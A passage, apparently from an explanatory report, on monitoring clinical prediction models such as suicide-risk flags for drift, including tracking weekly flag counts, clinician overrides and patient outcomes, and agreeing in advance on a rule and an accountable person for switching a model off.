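A small group of clinics can't detect drift this way, and even the veterans' service would need about a year to notice that deaths among flagged patients had changed by a third. Small services need to pool their results or watch for faults that show up sooner. For example, Vanderbilt's neurology clinics had about 300 visits and 23 flags a week. The weekly number of flags would normally vary by chance between 14 and 32, so staff could notice within a week or two if a broken data feed halved it. They could also track missing data and the share of flags that clinicians respond to.

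Nonalgorithmic also recommends recording every alert that staff override and every output they reverse. Records from a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted payment approval show why this is useful. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after human review. An override does not prove that a suicide model's flag was wrong, so the hospital would also have to track what happened to the patient.

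Before a model goes into use, managers should agree on a rule for switching it off. A failed data feed or an untested software update could justify stopping at once. A PPV too low to justify the action that follows a flag, a sharp fall in sensitivity for one group, or too few staff to respond could instead trigger a review by a set date. The rule should name someone with the authority to act at night and at weekends. Staff also need to know straight away that the model is off, because otherwise a clinician may take the absence of a flag as reassurance.
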